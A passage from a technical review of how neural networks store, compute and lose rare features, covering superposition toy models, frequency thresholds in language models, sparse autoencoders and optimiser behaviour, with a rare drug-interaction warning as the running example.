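| 0.31 | 10% of A's | 0.12 times A's |
| 0.5 | 25% of A's | 0.5 times A's |

The middle column gives the limit when B is extremely important; an ordinary B would have to be even more frequent. When five features are spread evenly in a plane, like the corners of a pentagon, neighbouring features have an overlap of 0.31. Elhage and colleagues found such pentagons in their trained networks, which had also learned slightly negative biases and longer vectors that made up for the lost signal.

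The pentagon also shows how a feature's frequency can still affect whether it is stored. Its five features were equally important, and each was active on 5% of inputs. When the researchers made one feature rarer, the other four moved closer to it and it took up less room. When it became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions, with the rare feature at zero. The two-feature formula doesn't predict this because it keeps A fixed. In the plane, making room for a fifth feature pushes the other four out of their opposite pairs, so they interfere with one another even on inputs where the fifth is absent. The loss from this interference doesn't shrink as the fifth feature becomes rarer, but the benefit of storing that feature does.

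### Noise from many active features

The bias worked so well for two features because the false alarms had a maximum size. In a real layer, many features are active at once, and each adds a little positive or negative interference to all the others. The total behaves like random noise. A bias big enough to cancel the largest possible total would also remove the signal, so some false alarms are unavoidable.

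Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, worked out what this costs. They let an active feature take values between 0 and 2, so that its average value is 1. With $E$ features active on average and $m$ dimensions, the noise on each feature has a variance of about

$$\sigma^2 \approx \frac{4}{3} \cdot \frac{E}{m}$$

if the features greatly outnumber the dimensions. A more negative bias lets through fewer false alarms but removes more of the signal. For features with frequency $p$, the best bias is roughly

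$$-\sigma \sqrt{2 \ln (1/p)}$$

When features share dimensions, a feature's frequency matters again because the two kinds of error occur on different inputs. False alarms can happen whenever the feature is absent, which for a rare feature is nearly always, while lost signal adds to the loss only when the feature is present. The rarer the feature, the more the average loss favours suppressing false alarms over preserving the signal needed to detect it.

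Applied to one feature at a time, the formula gives a bias about 3.0 standard deviations of the noise below zero for a feature that occurs once in a hundred inputs, and 5.3 below for one that occurs once in a million. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and 50 active features, $\sigma$ is about 0.26, so the two biases would be about $-0.8$ and $-1.4$. The formula is meant for very rare features and small noise, and it overstates the size of both biases here. The rarer feature's values average 1, so a bias of $-1.4$ would erase most of its occurrences, and the network would gain little by keeping it.

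The effect is weak, though. To keep the bias at a given size, the width has to grow in proportion to $E \ln(1/p)$. Going from one in a hundred to one in a million makes a feature 10,000 times rarer but only triples the width it needs. Importance doesn't enter the formula, since it multiplies the false alarms and the lost signal equally. A very important feature could still do better, because giving it a direction with less noise would reduce the loss more.

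### Guo, Liu and Gore's transition

Guo and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale than earlier work, using 10,000 equally important features in their main experiments. They trained each network for 30,000 steps, with a fresh batch of inputs at every step.

The researchers began with features of equal frequency. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with vectors of ordinary length and one with vectors close to zero. Because the features were statistically identical, chance must have determined which ones the network dropped, presumably through the starting weights. The share of features that the network stored, however, hardly varied over ten repetitions. The stored group grew with network width, and above a critical width every feature had a vector of about the same length. The researchers call the two conditions partial and full representation. Even in partial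 representation, the networks always stored more features than they had dimensions.

A comparison of costs explains where the transition falls. For values between 0 and 2, a dropped feature adds about

$$\frac{4}{3} \cdot \frac{E}{n}$$

to the loss, which is its frequency times the average square of its value. The width of the network makes no difference to this. When all features are stored, each adds about

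$$\frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{E^2}{nm} \ln \frac{n}{E}$$

which falls as the network gets wider. The two are equal at a width of $\frac{1}{2} E \ln(n/E)$. The actual transition comes at twice this width, because storing one more feature also adds noise to all the features already there:

$$m^* \approx E \ln \frac{n}{E}$$

With 10,000 features and 50 active on average, the formula gives about 265 dimensions, and the trained networks represented every feature from about 350 dimensions up. A layer can therefore store every feature with a few percent as many dimensions as features. The width it needs depends mostly on how many features are active at the same time, because the total number of features appears only inside a logarithm. The critical width also rises when the number of active features varies more from input to input. Earlier work on distillation had proposed a minimum width for student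 networks that has the same form.

Bal found what looks like the same condition in a far smaller network, with 160 features in 20 dimensions and each feature active on 1% of inputs. The network reconstructed its inputs well, and the features' vectors were longer than 1. But each feature overlapped slightly with a great many others, so it scored only 0.08 on the usual measure of how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. That was low enough for the analysis to count all 160 as dropped.

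Guo and colleagues then made the frequencies unequal, setting the frequency of the $i$-th feature in proportion to $i^{-\epsilon}$, so a larger exponent $\epsilon$ means a steeper fall from common to rare. More frequent features were now more likely to get vectors. In the theory that fits the results, a network represents features in order of frequency as it widens, with the rarest last. Steeper distributions raised the critical width, so the network had to be wider to store the last features. They also lowered the overall loss, because frequent features, which account for most of the activity, occupied a larger effective share of the dimensions and had less noise.

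*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) had already reported the same tendency to store frequent features in a similar toy model. This fairly directly supports the claim that a network short of dimensions loses rare features first. Too few examples can't explain the loss, because with batches of 10,000 inputs, even a feature with a frequency of 0.1% appeared about 300,000 times in training.

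All the features were equally important, so the experiment doesn't measure how much extra importance would protect a rare, high-stakes one. Much of the detailed analysis also used a frequency exponent of 0.2, at which the most common of the 10,000 features is only about six times as frequent as the rarest. The clear division into stored and dropped features held up to an exponent of about 1, but at 2 the length of the vectors declined smoothly from common features to rare ones. Shi and colleagues cite measurements that put the exponent for word frequencies in natural text near 1, which is near the top of the range where the division held. A rare feature in a real language model might therefore fade gradually as the model shrinks, rather than disappear suddenly.

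Rare features can also survive in a form that is harder to detect. Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network with 800 dimensions to compress and reconstruct which words occur in a text. A linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to the paper's chosen standard, and another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear one. The two features in opposite directions illustrate why. Shi and colleagues calculate that if both are equally frequent and either on or off, the best linear readout captures half of each feature's variance however rare they are, while a ReLU captures nearly all of it once they are rare enough. A researcher who looks for a rare feature with a linear probe, a linear readout trained on the student's activations, could therefore conclude that the feature has been lost when the student can still recover it.

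### When the most frequent features disappear

A small experiment had earlier produced the opposite order. Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, gave the features of the ReLU model different frequencies and trained it with five features in two dimensions and with 80 features in 20 dimensions, using eight random starts for each. When the features were equally important, the networks failed to learn the few most frequent ones and stored rarer ones instead. Jain had expected the reverse and had no clear explanation.

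Readers of the post suggested two explanations. One argued that frequent features interfere the most, since they disturb whatever shares their dimensions nearly all the time. Dropping two of them might make room for five rarer ones, which together could be worth more. This follows the same marginal-value rule, except that frequency increases the interference a feature causes as well as its benefit. The other reader, Jake Ward, suspected that some features were active on almost every input, in which case the network could have put their average value into the bias.

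The second explanation is easy to check. If the network outputs the average value of a dropped feature, the remaining loss is the variance of that feature, which for values between 0 and 1 is

$$\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}$$

For small $p$ this grows with frequency, but it peaks at $p = 2/3$ and then falls. Dropping a feature that is active on every input adds 0.083 to the loss, the same as dropping one that is active on a third of inputs. If two equally important features compete for one dimension, with A active on every input and B on half of them, the loss is 0.083 from dropping A, 0.104 from dropping B, and 0.167 from storing both in opposite directions without biases. The best of these three arrangements therefore drops A, even though it is active more often.

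Jain objected that the frequent features vanished only when all features were equally important. This doesn't necessarily count against either explanation. In one of the other scenarios, the most frequent features were also the most important, which would have protected them. In another, they were the least important, so their loss would have looked like the network simply dropping unimportant features.

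Of Jain's scenarios, this second one is closest to a loss that reflects high stakes, because the rarest features were the most important. The networks never gave any feature its own dimension in this scenario, but judging by the overall size of the weights, they stored roughly 44 of 80 features, compared with about 25 when importance and frequency rose together. Important features seem to leave more room for the rest when they are rare than when they are common.

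The two experiments hardly contradict each other, because they differ so much in scale. In Guo and colleagues' networks, a typical feature was active on well under 1% of inputs. The variance formula then reduces to $p/3$ (or its equivalent for values up to 2), so dropping a more frequent feature always raises the loss more. Jain's networks had few features, and the reversal makes most sense if the most common ones were active on a large share of inputs. Jain also didn't test whether longer training would change the result, which Bal found to matter even in tiny networks. The larger experiment is the better guide for a behaviour needed once in a million inputs. The smaller one suggests that a network can drop a very frequent feature if guessing a fixed value does nearly as well.

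### Features that matter only in some contexts

So far each feature has had a fixed importance, but how much a feature matters usually depends on context. The name of a blood thinner may be common in medical text but critical only when the patient also takes a drug that interacts with it. A network might be able to save capacity by letting features share a dimension if they are never important at the same time.

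*Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* tested this with 20 features in ten dimensions. For each input, the loss counted either the first ten features or the last ten, chosen at random. Which features were active did not depend on this choice. The networks stored about 16 to 18 features and favoured those with the highest average importance. They looked much like networks trained on fixed importances, and they overlapped features from the same group as readily as features from different groups. A feature that the loss ignores on a given input can still be active and interfere with the features that count.

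When the author set the irrelevant features' values to zero as well as their importance, the networks stored all 20 features without any interference within a group. A network could get the same benefit by storing narrower features, such as "a repetition, in a comedy" instead of "a repetition", but it would have to infer the context from the input, which it could not do in this experiment.

For the drug warning, this means that the importance of the drug-name feature to the loss is averaged over every mention of the drug, so the harmless mentions dilute the few dangerous ones. A feature for the dangerous combination would be inactive almost all the time, so it would cause very little interference and could take little capacity to store. But the combination is not given in the input, so the network has to compute it.

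### Storing a feature and computing it

The network in the ReLU toy model only stores features. It receives them ready-made and has to pass them through a narrow layer. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies how much more a network needs to compute new features from old ones. Its main example is a long list of pairwise ANDs, outputs that are on exactly when two particular inputs are both on. Recognising that two interacting drugs occur together is one such AND.

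If only a few features are active at once, storing $M$ features takes roughly $\log M$ dimensions. Adler and Shavit proved that computing $M$ such features takes at least roughly $M \log M$ parameters, or $\sqrt{M \log M}$ neurons in the kind of network they consider. They proved this by counting parameter settings. $M$ outputs can be arranged in $M!$ ways, and a network that can be set up to produce any of these arrangements needs a different parameter setting for each. Distinguishing the settings takes at least $\log_2 (M!)$ bits, which is over 18 million bits for a million outputs. A similar bound holds for a network that is allowed to get some of its inputs wrong. They also constructed networks that come close to the limit. Ignoring constant factors, a million features need about 20 dimensions to store and about 4,500 neurons to compute.

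This count doesn't depend on frequency, so an AND that matters once in a million inputs takes as many bits to specify as one that matters every day. In storage, a feature's rarity can cancel out, because the interference it causes shrinks along with the benefit of keeping it. But a computation needs the same number of parameters however rarely it is used, so the reduction in loss per parameter falls in direct proportion to frequency. A student with too few parameters may therefore have plenty of room to represent a rare danger and still reduce its loss more by using its parameters for something common.

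Adler and Shavit present their bound as a limit on how far anyone can distil or compress a model without losing abilities. Shi and colleagues are more cautious. The bound concerns an architecture that must be able to compute every function in a large family, and a single specialised function can need much less capacity. Applying the bound to distillation would require showing that the student's task resembles the family in the proof.

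Training doesn't always find the economical solutions. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rarely active features. An early version seemed to handle more features than it had neurons, but a later analysis traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of the features in the task. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and trained with squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the other half. Changing only the loss, by raising the error to a power between 2.5 and 8, spread the errors almost evenly over all 100 features. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron worked for 10 to 12 features. A higher power makes one large error count for more than many small ones, and dropping a feature causes large errors.

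A network can also contain a computed feature without using it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND of the inputs from suitable random, untrained networks. So a probe that finds the dangerous combination of drugs in a student's activations may be detecting something that was there by accident. To find out whether the student will give the warning, a developer has to test it on inputs that call for one, or change the feature inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

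## Frequency thresholds measured in trained networks

Researchers don't know how often each item occurs in ordinary text, as they do for the features in a toy model. To measure how rare an item can be before a language model fails to learn it, they often mix invented material into the text in known amounts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, did this with invented biographies. Below a certain frequency, their models learned almost nothing about the people described, even after thousands of exposures. This threshold was higher for smaller models.

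### Biographies mixed with web text

Gu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, so no detail gave a clue to another. A biography's five sentences appeared in a new order and with new wording each time it came up in training. The mixing ratio, $r$, is the biographies' share of the training tokens. To test recall, the researchers gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only the exact answer. Random guessing would score 0.44%.

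With 320,000 biographies and 32 billion training tokens, small models recalled almost nothing. Above a critical size, recall rose quickly to more than 60%, and at higher mixing ratios this jump occurred in smaller models. Recall also rose sharply when the mixing ratio increased at a fixed model size. A model with 70 million parameters recalled 0.8% of the details at a ratio of 0.25, 7% at 0.3, 28% at 0.35 and 58% at 0.45. These are averages over three random seeds, which agreed closely, though the researchers did not repeat every experiment because of the cost. The loss on biographies also changed abruptly, so the strict scoring did not create the effect.

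Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long at a ratio of 0.2, until each biography had come up about 3,000 times, but recall was still near zero. At high ratios, the number of steps needed to reach a given recall grew in proportion to $1/r$, as expected if the model only needed a fixed number of exposures. Below about 0.4, the number grew much faster. At 0.25, reaching 40% recall took more than twice as many steps as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios.

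The model was also big enough to hold the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier trained models on invented biographies alone and found that they stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter. This section therefore measures capacity in bits unless stated otherwise. A birth date in Gu and colleagues' data has 33,600 possible values, so it takes 15 bits to store, and the other four details bring a biography to about 46 bits. All 320,000 biographies take about 15 million bits, and the model's 70 million parameters should be able to store about 140 million. The biographies needed about a tenth of the model's capacity but took up almost none of it.

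### The knapsack theory

Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem, in which a network has a fixed number of bits and stores whatever lowers its loss most. They define capacity as the mutual information between the trained model and the data, or how many bits the model contains about the particular world that produced its training text. They then ask what a perfectly trained model with $M$ bits would store.

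For arbitrary facts, the answer is simple. Suppose a fact's answer has an entropy of $H$ bits, as a birth date has 15. Storing it takes $H$ bits, and a model without it loses $H$ bits each time the fact comes up. Each stored bit therefore lowers the average loss by the fact's frequency, however surprising the answer is. If a model trains only on facts that all have frequency $p$, with $H_{\text{tot}}$ bits between them, its lowest possible loss is

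$$F(M) = C + p \cdot \max(H_{\text{tot}} - M, \; 0)$$

where $C$ is the loss that remains once it has stored every fact. This is a straight line down to $C$, so a model of any size stores as many facts as will fit, without a threshold.

Web text is different because it always contains something more to learn, with smaller and smaller benefits. Its loss typically follows a power law in model size:

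$$F_{\text{web}}(M) = C' + A\, M^{-\alpha}$$

Differentiating this gives the benefit of one more bit, $A \alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)}$, which counts with a weight of $1-r$ because web text makes up that share of the data. A fact that makes up a share $p$ of the biography data has an overall frequency of $f = rp$. By the marginal-value rule for dividing capacity, a model should start storing the fact only when

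$$f > (1-r)\, A \alpha \, M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

For small $r$, the threshold frequency is therefore proportional to

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Recall jumps because all the biographies are equally frequent, so they all become worth storing at the same model size. A model below that size uses all its capacity for web text, and any capacity added beyond it goes to the biographies until the model has stored them all. The 320,000 biographies contain 15 million bits, which take only about 7 million extra parameters to store, so recall goes from none of the biographies to all of them over a small range of model sizes.

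Under this theory, frequency alone determines which isolated facts a model stores, because a longer or more surprising answer raises the loss gap and the capacity needed to store it by the same amount. The experimental results differed slightly from this prediction. At a mixing ratio of 0.4, the 70-million-parameter model recalled 41% to 51% of the other details but only 17% of birth dates. Birth dates have far more possible values and count as correct only if day, month and year all match.

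### Measuring the exponent

To test the predicted exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law. The biographies made up 1% of the training data. For each model size, they went from the most common group to the rarest and recorded the frequency of the first group with recall below 80%. This threshold frequency scaled as model size to the power $-1.15$. The theory had predicted $-1.28$, using the $\alpha$ of 0.283 obtained from the loss on web text.

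A model a tenth of the size needs a fact to occur about 14 times as often according to the measured exponent, or about 19 times as often according to the predicted one. If a teacher can just barely learn a warning that appears once in a million inputs, a student with a tenth of the parameters, trained on the same mixture, would need the warning to appear at least 14 times in a million.

### Training on half of the biographies

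A model that can't store the biographies of 1.28 million equally rare people may be able to store half of them if each appears twice as often. Gu and colleagues tested this with a 410-million-parameter model at a mixing ratio of 0.2, keeping a random subset of the biographies and repeating it more often. The exposure counts below follow from the size of each subset and the length of training.

| Biographies kept | Length of training | Exposures of each biography | Recall |
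|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | normal | about 50 | 0.4% |
| 1,280,000 | four times normal | about 200 | near zero |
| 800,000 | normal | about 80 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | normal | about 89 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | normal | about 100 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | normal | about 200 | 23.5% |

Recall seems to be measured over all 1.28 million people, including those left out of training. If so, the model trained on half of them recalled about three-quarters of the details it had been taught, and the one trained on a quarter recalled about 94%. Recall collapsed when the number of biographies rose from 720,000 to 800,000, although each one appeared only a tenth less often.

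The second and last rows show the cause of the loss most clearly. The model saw each biography about 200 times in both runs, but the longer run spread those exposures over four times as much text, and its model learned almost nothing from them. An item's share of the training data therefore mattered more than the number of times the model saw it.

Training on half the biographies lowered the average score on five general benchmarks by only about one percentage point compared with training on web text alone. Gu and colleagues also raised the frequency of facts without discarding any biographies. They took real Wikipedia biographies, added short versions that listed only the name, birth date and occupation, and kept the mixing ratio fixed. Because the short versions stated each fact in fewer tokens, the facts appeared more often in training. When the added versions amounted to 30% of the original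 text, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

### Procedures as well as facts

A threshold that applied only to facts such as birthdays would matter less for safety, because refusing a dangerous request depends more on a general skill than on a single fact. Gu and colleagues replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a mathematics dataset with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points. When they mixed this dataset with web text, performance again jumped sharply as model size or mixing ratio increased. A typical run at a ratio of 0.4 covered less than 5% of the 99 million possible problems, but the model solved 60% of problems drawn from the full range, so it had not simply memorised the answers. The same jumps appeared when the task was finding the largest of 30 numbers, which has far more possible inputs.

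A procedure has an advantage over a list of facts when they compete for capacity. All slope problems use the same procedure, so their frequencies add up, whereas each biography must appear often enough on its own to be learned. In the second task, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples. A general rule for recognising drug interactions would likewise benefit from every interaction in the data, but knowledge of a particular pair would depend on that pair's own frequency, which could fall below the threshold.

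### The quantization model

The idea of a threshold goes back at least to the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, in which a network learns its separate skills, or "quanta", in order of how much they reduce the loss. If every skill has the same loss gap, this is simply the order of frequency. The model also assumes that the frequencies follow a power law, so that the $k$-th most common skill has frequency

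$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

A network that has learned the first $n$ skills still has excess loss on all the rarer ones. Adding up their frequencies gives a total excess loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. Since the number of skills that fit is proportional to the number of parameters, $N$, the excess loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Researchers had measured this smooth power law in real models, but here it results from many sudden gains, each too small to show in the average loss.

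The rarest skill that fits has a frequency proportional to $N^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the same exponent as in Gu and colleagues' threshold. In both cases, the threshold is the slope of a power-law loss curve. Gu and colleagues' later theory assumes less, because it requires only that the loss on web text follow a power law and does not divide that text into skills. The exponent $\alpha$ varies with the data and the method of fitting. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 for the Pythia models on a different text collection, which would mean that an item must be 12 times as frequent for a model a tenth of the size to learn it.

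According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. In the model, a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency, which makes sense only for plain stochastic gradient descent, and language models are normally trained with other optimisers. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the model treats skills as independent and leaves out how they build on one another.

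### Forgetting between exposures

The knapsack theory describes a perfectly trained model, so it doesn't explain how actual training arrives at such a division. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues studied this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), using 32 regression tasks of different frequencies that shared a layer of limited width, so capacity here means the number of dimensions. The best layer keeps the features with the largest loss contributions, as a linear autoencoder does, and the trained networks followed this ranking closely.

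Huang and colleagues then presented a rare task in larger doses with longer gaps between them, keeping its overall frequency the same. The longer the gaps, the less the networks learned, especially the narrow ones. A narrow network briefly represented the rare task after each dose, but updates from the common tasks erased it before the next. Wide networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it. In their analysis, features compete for a layer's limited capacity, and a rare feature lasts only if its loss contribution exceeds that of the layer's weakest common feature. Otherwise the common feature eventually displaces it, and the network repeatedly learns and forgets the rare feature.

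They found similar behaviour in language models. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks, comparison and modular addition on random tokens. Task frequency ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the comparison task at much lower frequencies than smaller ones. Only larger models trained on frequent examples generalised on modular addition. Again, longer gaps between appearances of a task led to higher loss at the same overall frequency.

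A theory of capacity alone doesn't predict that last result, since the gaps don't change the model's size or the data it has to represent. Some of what looks like a capacity threshold in Gu and colleagues' experiments may therefore be forgetting. They spread their biographies evenly through training, which should have limited forgetting, but the web text in between could still have undone much of the learning. Either way, competition from common material is the cause. The small networks could learn each of Huang and colleagues' regression tasks separately, so when they failed to learn a task in the mixture, it was not because the task was too hard for them. Huang and colleagues caution that they did not test extreme frequencies or models trained for very long.

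### Facts in real training data

When researchers haven't planted a fact in the training data themselves, they have to estimate its frequency indirectly. Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about subjects with Wikipedia articles, and took an article's monthly page views as a stand-in for how often its subject comes up in training data. For each model, they found the popularity above which it answered 60% of questions correctly. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold fell roughly as a power of model size, as predicted, though at different rates. The relationship is loose enough that when they used it in reverse to estimate the size of GPT-4o, they got 226 billion parameters with a 95% confidence interval from 39 billion to 1.3 trillion.

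In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the quality of the references roughly followed

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

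where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of publications on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation. The study is observational, and its lead author co-founded the service that graded the references, although the other four authors checked the grading independently.

Quality changed gradually here. The share of fully verified references fell from 72% for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters to 63% at 70 billion and 30% at 8 billion. Individual facts could still have sharp thresholds, because each topic mixes well-known papers with obscure ones. Consistent with this, the correctly recalled papers had a median of 806 citations for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 2,419 for the one with 8 billion parameters, as if the smaller model had kept only the best-known ones. The formula implies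 that a model a tenth of the size would need a topic with more than a thousand times as many publications to score as well. That is much larger than Gu and colleagues' factor of 14, probably in part because more publications on a topic also mean more separate facts to learn.

Models still produce answers below the frequency threshold. When a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave nine political science references, eight were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years. A small medical assistant that has lost a rare warning could similarly give a fluent, common type of answer with no sign that the warning is missing.

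Models do not always learn and retain facts in order of frequency. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts models learned and forgot between checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart. Models recalled frequent facts better overall, but they forgot 5.2% of facts that had appeared more than a thousand times in an interval and learned 8% of those that had appeared ten times or fewer. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) compared models of several sizes and architectures trained on the same data. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones, so a test of common facts would be a poor way to tell which model has kept more rare ones.

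### Rare concepts in sparse autoencoders

One way to check whether a student still represents a rare feature is to train a sparse autoencoder on its activations. This second network breaks the activations down into a dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns the dictionary by minimising average reconstruction error, usually with a penalty or limit on the number of active features. The size of the dictionary limits how many features it can separate. The autoencoder is therefore subject to the same pressure as the student, because its capacity is limited and its training loss is an average that doesn't weight errors by their stakes.

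Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. To see what determined whether a concept had a feature, they looked up 100 to 200 words in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Common elements almost always had their own feature, while rare ones usually did not.

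The threshold was similar in all four categories. A dictionary became more likely than not to contain a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live features (those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens). Templeton and colleagues conclude that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features, while their largest had only about 12 million. A drug warning needed once in a million inputs, each a thousand tokens long, could be about that rare, and a dictionary would need about 80 times as many live features as their largest to have a separate feature for it.

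Tests on artificial activations can show more precisely what an autoencoder misses, because the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues combined 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with frequencies from about one in 16 down to one in 300,000. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 entries, enough for every feature. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all of the recovered features were among the most frequent, yet the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance.

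The same three designs recovered almost nothing even when every feature was equally frequent, so rarity is not the whole explanation. TopK recovered 99.9% in that case, so its drop to 43% better measures the effect of uneven frequencies. A shortage of dictionary entries can't explain the drop. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points to slow learning as one cause, because the same error produces a smaller update for a rarer feature, and proposes a training method that compensates for this. When there are too few entries for all the features, researchers expect some features to be missed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains dictionaries of 4,096 entries on data with 16,384 features and assumes that they learn roughly the first 4,096, apparently the most frequent ones. The data come from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), in which Chanin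 and Garriga-Alonso also found that good reconstruction does not guarantee good features.

A developer who finds no feature for a dangerous drug combination in a student's autoencoder therefore can't conclude that the student has lost it. The autoencoder may have dropped the feature, or it may represent the combination through several broader features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", which together identify New York City. Comparing the teacher's dictionary with the student's doesn't solve the problem, because a feature near the threshold could appear in only one of them by chance. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether repeated training runs find the same features, reports that the link between a feature's frequency and its reproducibility grows stronger as dictionaries get larger.

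Finding a feature is not conclusive either. Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of their autoencoders at random values, and these autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests of interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90). A developer could instead train an autoencoder on text with many examples of the dangerous combination, which might bring the feature above the threshold. Whether this works depends on whether the feature is missing because the combination is rare in the autoencoder's training data or because it is rare in the model's. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which explained the rare concepts missing from their autoencoders, because Claude and the autoencoders were trained on very similar mixtures of text.

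## Behaviours that training shows rarely or never

Gu and colleagues' small models failed to learn biographies that they had seen thousands of times. A student can also lack a behaviour for a simpler reason: none of its training inputs called for it. Suppose a behaviour matters on one input in ten million, and a developer distils a student on ten million inputs sampled at random from ordinary use. On average such a sample contains one example, but the chance that it contains none is

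$$(1 - 10^{-7})^{10^7} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

The chance of five or more examples is below half a percent. If people then use the student a billion times, about a hundred uses will call for the behaviour. The developer would need about 30 million inputs to have a 95% chance of at least one example.

More capacity cannot help a student learn a behaviour that no input in the transfer set calls for, because the training loss is the same with or without the behaviour. More passes over the same ten million inputs do not help either. The teacher's full probabilities help only if its answers to other inputs carry the missing information, as they did for the handwritten threes that Hinton and colleagues left out of the transfer set.

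### Why rare items take longer to learn

A student that sees a few examples of a behaviour may still learn it, but slowly. Each step of gradient descent moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest, and a behaviour with frequency $f$ contributes only $f$ times its own gradient to the average gradient. If every step uses all the training inputs, the behaviour has a tiny effect on each step. With small batches, it has a larger effect on the few steps whose batch contains an example, and the total effect over a long run is about the same.

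Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a model in which each item has one parameter to itself. After $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the share of the initial error that remains is

$$(1 - \eta f)^t$$

so halving the error takes about $0.69/(\eta f)$ steps. Raising the learning rate doesn't solve the problem, because too high a rate makes training unstable on the most common items. For a simple classifier, they proved that the loss on a class falls in proportion to $1/(ft)$. A class that is 10,000 times rarer then needs 10,000 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

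They found a similar gap in real networks. When they trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the loss on the rarest words hardly fell. With Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, the loss fell for both rare and common words. They also trained an image classifier on ten common classes of about 5,000 images each and about 10,000 artificial classes of five images each, so common and rare classes each made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, even though every step used every image. Adam made progress on both halves with the same network, so a lack of capacity can't explain gradient descent's failure.

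Adam divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, which offsets much of the weakness of a rare item's signal. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, changes every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose whether to increase or decrease it. Kunstner and colleagues proved that, on the simple classifier, how fast sign descent learns a class doesn't depend on how often that class appears.

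Real skills share parameters, though. *Physics of Skill Learning* disputes the quantization model's rule that learning time grows as $1/f$, where $f$ is a skill's frequency. It studies two skills that depend on the same 1,000 parameters. With SGD, the rarer skill's learning time grew roughly as $1/f$. With sign descent, it levelled off at about twice the common skill's time as the imbalance grew, because the common skill's larger gradient determines nearly every sign until the network has learned that skill, after which the rare skill's gradient does. Adam's result fell between the two. If skills are learned one after another like this, learning time depends more on a skill's rank than on its frequency. With frequencies proportional to $1/n^2$, the hundredth skill would take 100 times as long as the first, whereas the $1/f$ rule predicts 10,000 times.

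The queue probably breaks down for extremely rare behaviours, because most batches contain no example of them. For Adam, a rough calculation puts this point at about one appearance every 1,000 batches, because the default settings average squared gradients over about 1,000 steps. Suppose a behaviour has parameters to itself and appears once every $n$ batches. While $n$ is well below 1,000, the typical gradient shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each appearance moves the parameters about $\sqrt{n}$ times the learning rate, and learning time grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. Beyond 1,000, the movement per appearance levels off at about 32 times the learning rate, so learning time grows in proportion to $n$ again. With batches of 1,000 inputs, a behaviour needed once in ten million inputs appears every 10,000 batches, which is well past that point.

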